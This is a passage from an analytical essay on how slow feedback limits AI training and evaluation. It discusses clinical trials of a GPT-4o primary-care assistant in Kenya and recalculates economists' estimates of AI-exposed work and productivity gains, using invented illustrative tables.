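Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported figures imply that roughly 29% of their visits had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% for the other clinicians, and roughly 48% had a treatment error, compared with 55%.

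Penda also phoned patients eight days later. In the group treated with AI, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group treated without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 38.5% of patients responded. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o powered the assistant, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

This result is compatible with a real benefit. The share of patients not feeling better was 3.8% with AI and 4.3% without it, a fall of about 12%, which is close to the 13% drop in treatment errors. By the formula used earlier for the statin trial, confirming that fall would take about 24,000 patients per group, but fewer than 8,000 per group responded. Confirming the fall in diagnostic errors takes only about 1,100 rated visits per group. Expert judgements can therefore detect an improvement with far fewer patients, as long as the errors the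 experts count affect patients' health.

A later trial of the same assistant had more complete follow-up. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and lost track of only about 1% of them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as an expert panel defined it. The table compares the two studies.

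| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan with AI |
| Patients' outcome | Not feeling better after 8 days: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
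| Statistically significant difference in outcome | No | No |

In the later trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, which may explain why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

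The experts' ratings may partly reflect better record-keeping. In both studies the experts judged the written record, which the assistant prompts clinicians to complete. A clinician who gives the same treatment but writes clearer notes could receive a higher rating. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or started treating it. Clinicians using AI also identified fewer adults as being at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%).

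Another explanation is that most patients recover anyway. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits in the first study, but only about 4% of the patients who responded were not feeling better eight days later. Infections, which often clear up without treatment, were the most common diagnoses in the later trial.

Neither study followed patients for long enough to measure slow outcomes. A missed case of high blood pressure may cause a stroke ten years later but is unlikely to affect how the patient feels over the next two weeks. The studies therefore can't show whether better ratings predict better health in the cases where people depend on ratings most.

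Korom and colleagues also had AI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1 may have been more consistent than the physicians, or it may have applied the same standards of good care as GPT-4o. A developer who used GPT-4.1 as the judge in training could not tell which explanation was right without outcome data.

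### Whether skill carries over from fast tasks to slow ones

Training on judgements would matter less if a model could become good at slow work by practising fast work. Karpathy is cautious about this. He thinks tasks without a reward have to rely on such generalisation or on imitation, and he uses this to explain why AI is advancing quickly in mathematics and programming but more slowly in strategic work and tasks that depend on context and common sense.

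The hopeful view is that slow and fast tasks use many of the same abilities. Reading a patient's record, noticing a contradiction and working out what follows from it are useful whether the outcome is known after a day or after ten years. A model that gets better at these skills on fast tasks should also make better decisions on slow ones.

AI Consult provides some evidence that a general model can transfer well enough to satisfy experts on decision quality. Penda gave GPT-4o, a general model, a description of its clinics, local guidelines and some examples, rather than training a medical model on its own patients. Experts in the later trial reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

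But much of that skill probably came from reading. Medical guidelines summarise trials that took years, so a model that has learned them benefits from outcomes that other people waited for, and can recommend statins sensibly without any practice. Reading helps least where nobody has recorded the outcomes, as with a new drug or an unfamiliar kind of investment. Those are also the tasks for which developers most need skill to carry over from other tasks.

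Forecasting offers a more direct test, because people can score forecasts over any period. Turtel and colleagues' results are evidence that skill carries over from older questions to newer ones, but not that it carries over from questions that resolve soon to ones that resolve later.

Forecasting tournaments have the same limit, because organisers can rank entrants only on questions that have resolved. An AI system that does well in a three-month tournament has shown skill only at forecasting up to three months ahead. Human experts have a poor record at long-term political forecasting, which gives some reason to doubt that the system's skill would extend to longer periods. If distant political events are inherently hard to predict, neither fast training nor slow feedback would help much.

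To measure how quickly the advantage fades, researchers could train a model only on questions that resolve within a month, then compare it with its untrained version on questions that take one month, six months and two years to resolve. If the improvement halves with each longer period, little would be left at ten years. If it stays level, that would be good evidence for carry-over, although applying the result to ten-year questions would still be an extrapolation.

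### Being good at slow work and being able to show it

A model could be excellent at a slow task long before anyone could demonstrate it. Suppose a model chooses heart treatments slightly better than doctors do, so that 7.5% of its patients have a major cardiovascular event within five years instead of 8%. A trial would need to follow about 45,000 patients in each group for five years to detect this difference reliably. The model would be better than the doctors from its first choice, but for those five years the only evidence would be expert ratings, early indicators and incomplete results.

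The two Kenyan studies could have missed a modest benefit to patients because they measured outcomes over one or two weeks. The experts' ratings don't prove that patients are healthier. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which announces the later trial, puts the better decisions in its headline and reports below it that patients' outcomes did not differ significantly.

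The lack of proof also affects development. If two versions of a model differ only in how their decisions turn out after five years, a developer has no direct way to choose the better one and can't use training to favour it. Carry-over might still improve both versions, but any improvement in the skill the developer can't measure would be luck.

People have always worked under the same limit. Hospitals hire doctors based on their qualifications and colleagues' opinions of their decisions, without long-run results for most of their patients. Firms may accept AI on similar terms, as Utah did in its prescription pilot. But a doctor's habitual mistake affects only that doctor's patients, while a model could repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it before the first outcomes are known.

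## How estimates of the share of work change

Nobody has directly counted how much work has slow feedback. Economists have come closest when rating how well AI could learn O*NET tasks, because some of their ratings take feedback into account. Their data allow a rough estimate of how much counting feedback delay separately would change the published totals.

### One statement among 23

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) made an early attempt at such an estimate in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, four years before ChatGPT appeared. They studied machine learning in general, meaning programs that improve at a task through experience. Their rubric had 23 statements, including one that feedback on the task is immediate. Crowdsourced raters scored their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5 for 2,069 work activities, which O\*NET uses to group its 18,156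 tasks. Each task took its score from its activities.

The researchers combined the ratings into a single score for suitability for machine learning, which averaged 3.47. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest (3.9) and massage therapists lowest (2.78). The article gives no results for individual statements, so it doesn't show how much work the raters thought had slow feedback.

Feedback also has little influence on the combined score. If all 23 statements count equally, changing the feedback rating from 5 to 1 lowers the score by 4/23, or about 0.17. The middle half of tasks scored between 3.25 and 3.68. A task that scored 3.68 would still be above average, at 3.51, if raters learned that nobody could judge its results for ten years and lowered its feedback rating from 5 to 1.

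### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gave feedback a larger role. He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost it saves on them:

1. He used Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to find exposed tasks and weighted each occupation by its total wages. About 20% of US labour tasks were exposed.
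2. A study of computer vision had found that AI could profitably do 23% of exposed tasks. Applying this to all exposed work leaves 20% × 23% = 4.6%, which he treats as a share of GDP.
3. Two experiments with generative AI found average labour savings of 27%. Since labour is only part of total cost, he reduced this to 14.4%.
4. The gain is then 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over the decade.

He thought that even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In hard tasks, the right decision depends on many features of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success, so AI mostly has to learn by copying people. He classed 72.6% of the exposed work as easy, which splits the 4.6% into 3.3% easy and 1.3% hard, and assumed that AI would save a quarter as much on the hard tasks. The gain falls to

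4.6% × 14.4% × (0.726 + 0.274 × 0.25) ≈ 0.53%

Acemoglu calls the assumptions behind this split speculative and treats his share of easy tasks as an upper bound.

He defines hard tasks by their dependence on context and lack of an outcome measure, not by how long the outcome takes to appear. In his classification, "write" is easy and "evaluate the accuracy of data" is hard. These labels may be right on average, since much writing is routine and judging data often takes knowledge of where they came from. But someone who checks a table against the original records can settle its accuracy that day, while someone who writes an investment recommendation may wait years to see whether it was good. Classifying tasks by feedback latency would therefore move some work from hard to easy and some from easy to hard.

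*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, contrasts his forecast of productivity gains of about 0.06% a year with the immense effects that many others, including other academic economists, expect. Acemoglu cites Goldman Sachs' forecast of a 7% rise in global GDP and a baseline forecast by Korinek and Suh of 100% growth over ten years. Part of the gap arises because his figure covers tasks that AI takes over and tasks where it helps workers, but not improvements to work that machines already do, or new kinds of work. He also leaves out faster scientific progress because he considered large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years.

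Another objection is that the 23% share of profitable tasks is based on the costs of computer vision, and the costs of using a language model to read a contract may be very different. He partly tested this by allowing for cheaper computer chips and larger savings, which raised the gain only to about 0.9%. A much larger share of profitable tasks would raise it further and make the division between easy and hard tasks matter more.

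### Separate scores for checking, depth and feedback

Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of how readily AI could learn each task comes closest to measuring the three properties separately. Its eight scores include verification, feedback and decision depth, which is the number of decisions a task needs in which each depends on the last. Decision depth is the nearest to task length, although a long task may involve few decisions. A score of 10 means a task is ideal for reinforcement learning in that respect, so a low score on depth means a long chain of decisions.

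They scored 17,951 tasks for the first version of the paper in May 2026 and changed their main scoring model for a later revision.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Main scoring model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Tasks excluded because they need a body | 40.7% | 43.9% |
| Median verification score | 4 | 5 |
| Median decision-depth score | 4 | 5 |
| Median feedback score | 4 | 6 |

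The scores in the table cover only digital tasks, those that don't need a body. In the first version, the median score was 4 for both feedback and verification, so at least half of digital tasks, or about 30% of all tasks, scored 4 or below on each. In the revised version, no more than half of digital tasks scored below 6 on feedback. The work hardly changed in the months between the two versions, so most of the difference must come from the scoring.

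The medians don't show whether the digital tasks that are hard to check are also the ones that are slow to give feedback. Half of the tasks could have both problems, or each half could have a different one. An estimate based on task length or ease of checking would already allow for much of the feedback delay if the same tasks had both problems, but not if different tasks did.

Because the index averages the eight scores, a task with the lowest possible score for feedback and 8 on everything else still gets 68 out of 100. That is close to the average for correspondence clerks (68.6), the second-highest occupation in the first version. If a task's worst dimension limited how easily it could be learned, this task would score 0. Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights partly to avoid arbitrary choices about which dimension matters most. They also say delayed feedback slows learning but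 doesn't prevent it, which is more plausible for a delay of a few weeks than for one of ten years.

### What the single factor shows

Tomei and Klein Teeselink also checked whether their eight scores measure different things. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most across tasks. If the scores were unrelated, each combination would account for about an eighth of the variance. In the first version, the first combination accounted for 65%, with verification and feedback among its largest weights, and the others explained no more than random data would. This suggests that a task that scores well on one dimension usually scores well on the rest, so counting delay separately might add little.

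The published figures also imply that the correlation between the feedback and verification scores is roughly between 0.67 and 0.99. The first factor's contribution to this correlation is its variance multiplied by the two scores' weights, 5.196 × 0.41 × 0.39 ≈ 0.83. This factor explains about 87% of the variance in feedback and 79% in verification, so the remaining factors can add or subtract at most √(0.13 × 0.21), or about 0.16.

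If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, which is only an approximation for whole numbers from 1 to 10, the share of tasks below the median on both is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.83, this gives 41% of digital tasks. The other 9% of tasks with below-median feedback have above-median verification, and another 9% have the reverse. That is about 1,000 of the 10,640 digital tasks in each direction. Across the possible range of correlations, the number runs from about 240 to 1,400. Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published their task-level scores, from which a researcher could count the overlap exactly.

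These figures are based on a language model's scores, and the scoring method probably made the properties look more alike than they are. One model gave all eight scores for a task in a single response, after describing the task as a whole and predicting which dimension would be the main obstacle. An early judgment that the task was unsuitable could therefore have lowered every score. The revised version checked the results with two more models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. This tests whether the models agree, but each could make the same kind of error.

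Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 and people rate how far AI could speed up each task, using the same definition. Among digital tasks, an occupation's score on the revised index correlates at 0.38 with its GPT-4 rating and −0.10 with its human rating. This gap gives some reason to worry that language models share ideas about work that people don't hold, though the people may simply have rated worse than GPT-4.

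The feedback score is also a poor measure of delay, because it combines delay with how frequent and detailed the feedback is. In the rubric, 1 means feedback that is rare, delayed and impossible to break down, while 10 means continuous and immediate feedback on each step. A chess game that reveals only who won, a second after the last move, could therefore have the same score as a treatment plan whose effects appear one symptom at a time over five years, even though the first gives coarse feedback quickly and the second gives detailed feedback late.

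The rubric covers the signals a model would receive during training. Under the rubric, the scoring model must also allow for methods likely to exist within five years, including AI judges. An AI judge could grade a statin renewal within a second, so a scoring model might reasonably give the task a high feedback score even though its outcome comes late.

Even a perfectly measured correlation between ease of checking and feedback delay wouldn't mean that they are the same property. Better AI critics would make work easier to check without shortening the delay, so the high correlation is more useful for a rough estimate of today's work than for a forecast.

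The first factor explained a larger share of the variance in the revised version (69%), but the analysis also kept a second factor. The later data therefore show a stronger common pattern across the eight scores but don't support reducing them to one.

### How many tasks are long

Estimates of task length are also rough. Researchers at a 2025 hackathon wanted to know how much work depends on sequential coherence, the ability to maintain consistent quality over a long series of steps. As a proxy, they used the time a person needs to complete a task. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate this time for each O*NET task that people can do remotely, and calibrated its answers against about a hundred estimates of their own.

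About 80% of tasks took a person no more than eight hours, few took more than a week, and a handful took more than six months. However, the model's ranges for the tasks were wide. Three quarters of tasks took no more than one day by the lower estimates and no more than six days by the upper estimates. The estimate for doing research and publishing the findings ran from 40 hours to a year.

The researchers combined these task lengths with METR's seven-month doubling time. If length were the only obstacle, AI could do more than 80% of remote tasks by 2028 and nearly all of them by 2030. Faster doubling would bring those dates forward. But Mertens and colleagues' ratings suggest that task length may be a weaker obstacle outside programming than this method assumes.

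The model was told to leave out any time spent waiting. This makes sense for measuring how much work a person does, but it means that a prescription that takes two minutes to write counts as a two-minute task, however long its results take to appear. The 80% figure therefore includes an unknown number of short tasks with slow feedback.

### A recount of 100 invented tasks

These invented numbers show how the two counts can differ. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. Thirty are long, and the quality of 10 of these becomes clear late. Another 15 are short, and their quality also becomes clear late.

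| | Quality shows quickly | Quality shows late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Long | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

A forecaster who treats length as the obstacle to AI would exclude 30 of the 100 tasks, and one who treats delay as the obstacle would exclude 25. Their totals differ by five, but they disagree about 35 tasks. The first would exclude the 20 long tasks with quick results, such as a formal proof that takes months to write, and include the 15 short tasks with late results, such as a statin renewal. The second would do the reverse.

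Estimates with similar totals can therefore lead to very different advice. A government that planned retraining around task length would help people who write formal proofs and leave out those who renew prescriptions. If the obstacle is actually feedback delay, it would help the wrong people, even though its estimate of how many needed help was nearly right.

If length and delay are both obstacles, the number of tasks the forecaster excludes depends on how many are both long and late. Here, 30 tasks are long, 25 are late and 10 are both, so the forecaster would exclude 45. With the same numbers of long and late tasks, the forecaster would exclude only 30 if every late task were also long, and counting delay separately would not change the total. If no late task were long, the forecaster would exclude 55.

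Excluding a task because its outcome arrives late is also too strict, because developers can train on substitutes for that outcome. The counts show how much work AI couldn't learn directly from the work's own results in a reasonable time, but AI might still be able to do some of that work.

### Tasks, hours or wages

Counting each task once gives a two-minute renewal the same weight as a month-long project. Economists usually want the share of working time or wages, which can be very different from the share of tasks.

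Suppose each short task in the example takes two hours and each long task takes 40. Doing every task once takes 1,340 hours, and the long tasks take up 1,200 of them, or 90%. But people do most short tasks far more often than long ones. If they do each short task 20 times as often as each long one, every task takes up the same total time, and the share of long work falls back to 30%. Pay can also change the result. The last row of the table assumes equal total time for every task and hourly pay twice as high for late work.

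| What the share measures | Long | Late | Long or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Hours to do each task once | 90% | 32% | 92% |
| Total hours, if people do short tasks 20 times as often | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Wages, if late work also pays double | 32% | 40% | 56% |

Most published estimates use a mixture of these measures. O*NET has ratings of each task's importance and frequency, but not the hours it takes. Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight each task by its importance within the job, which makes almost no difference, since the weighted and unweighted scores have a correlation of 0.999. Acemoglu weights occupations by wages.

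Weighting the occupations themselves matters much more. Tomei and Klein Teeselink divided 888 occupations into four groups by whether each was above or below the median on exposure to language models and on their own learnability index. They counted the jobs in each group using 93.7 million online work profiles from October 2022. The wage shares in the table are rounded and come from multiplying the number of jobs by the average salary.

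| Exposure to language models | Learnability | Occupations | Jobs | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 45% | 75% | 80% |
| High | Low | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Low | High | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Low | Low | 44% | 16% | 11% |

If economists considered feedback, their estimates would probably change most for occupations with high exposure and low learnability, such as microbiologists. According to the first version of the paper, work in these occupations often lacks objective measures of success, is hard to simulate, or has subjective or very late feedback. These jobs pay about $123,000 on average and 44% are managerial or above, compared with $94,000 and 18% across all jobs. If slow feedback partly explains their low learnability scores, it affects a larger share of wages than of jobs.

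The job figures come from online profiles, which probably underrepresent manual workers, although the data provider's adjustment for this changes each group's share by no more than about one percentage point. The groups also depend on which tasks the index includes, and most occupations moved to a different group when the comparison covered only digital tasks.

### Where "late" begins

The share of late work also depends on how long a result has to take before it counts as late. Suppose that all 25 late tasks in the invented economy take more than a week to show their quality, 12 of them take more than three months and six take more than two years. The late share is then 25%, 12% or 6%, depending on the cut-off.

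A week was convenient for comparing the eight kinds of task, but a forecaster should choose a cut-off that suits the purpose. A developer who releases a new model every few months can use results that arrive within a few weeks, while a hospital that keeps the same system for five years may be able to use results that take two years.

The estimates also depend on the tolerance, which is the share of uncertainty that may remain. With a three-year cut-off, the statin renewal in the earlier example has quick feedback if half of the uncertainty may remain, but late feedback if only a tenth may.

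Rating scales have the same problem. In the first version of Tomei and Klein Teeselink's scores, a quarter of digital tasks had a feedback score of 3 or below, half had 4 or below, and three quarters had 7 or below. These are minimum shares, because many tasks can have the same score. If late feedback means a score of 3 or below, at least 15% of all tasks have it, and if it means 4 or below, at least 30% do. The rubric doesn't define which score separates a delay of a month from one of a year.

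Raters could avoid much of this by estimating a time instead of a score. They would first need to know whether to judge the quality of a decision or of its outcome. They could then estimate how long it would take to determine that quality, in days or years, and anyone could apply their own cut-off afterwards.

### A recount of the productivity estimate

Acemoglu's calculation can show what a different classification would do to an estimate for the whole economy. If e is the share of affected wages that are in easy tasks, and AI saves a quarter as much on hard ones, the productivity gain over ten years is

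0.66% × (e + (1 − e) / 4)

Moving ten percentage points of these wages from easy to hard lowers the gain by 0.66 × 0.10 × 0.75, or about 0.05 percentage points.

| Share of affected wages in easy tasks | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.66% |
| 72.6% (his estimate) | 0.53% |
| 62.6% | 0.48% |
| 50% | 0.41% |
| 25% | 0.29% |
| 0% | 0.17% |

Suppose the work AI affects had the same mix of tasks and wages as the invented economy, and every task with late feedback counted as hard and every task with quick feedback as easy. If we count tasks, 75% of the work is easy and the gain is 0.54%, close to Acemoglu's figure. If we weight by wages, only 60% is easy, because tasks with late feedback pay more, and the gain falls to 0.46%.

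There is a good argument against counting tasks with late feedback as hard in this calculation. The formula measures cost savings, and an AI system that drafts a statin renewal saves the doctor's time immediately, before anyone knows how the patient will do. Firms and hospitals adopt such systems based on expert opinion, as Utah's pilot did. On this view, late feedback hardly affects the productivity gain in the next few years.

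The argument holds if the quality of the work stays the same. If AI's renewals led to a few more heart attacks, the cost would appear years later in hospital bills and lost working time. The doctor would still have saved time, but the estimate would have overstated the benefit. Delayed feedback would also limit how much AI could improve at the task. Acemoglu's figure of a quarter for hard tasks is a guess about how large such limits are. If early indicators and expert judges were good enough to raise it to a half, moving ten points of wages from easy to hard tasks would lower the estimate by only about 0.03 points.

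These changes are all small compared with the disagreement between economists, because the affected tasks make up only 4.6% of GDP in this estimate. The effect of delay grows with that share. If AI could profitably do all of the 20% of work that Acemoglu counts as exposed, the same cost savings would raise productivity by 2.9%, and each ten points of wages moved from easy to hard would lower the gain by about 0.22 points. People who expect AI to do much more work than Acemoglu predicts therefore have more reason to find out how much of that work has slow feedback.

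The share of people's work with late results would also rise as AI took over tasks with quick results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected people's performance to become harder to evaluate over time, since the tasks that are easiest to measure tend to suit machine learning best. In the invented economy, 25 of the 100 tasks have late results. If AI took over the 55 short tasks with quick results, 25 of the 45 tasks left to people, or 56%, would have late results. If it then took over the 20 long tasks with quick results, all the tasks left to people would have late results.
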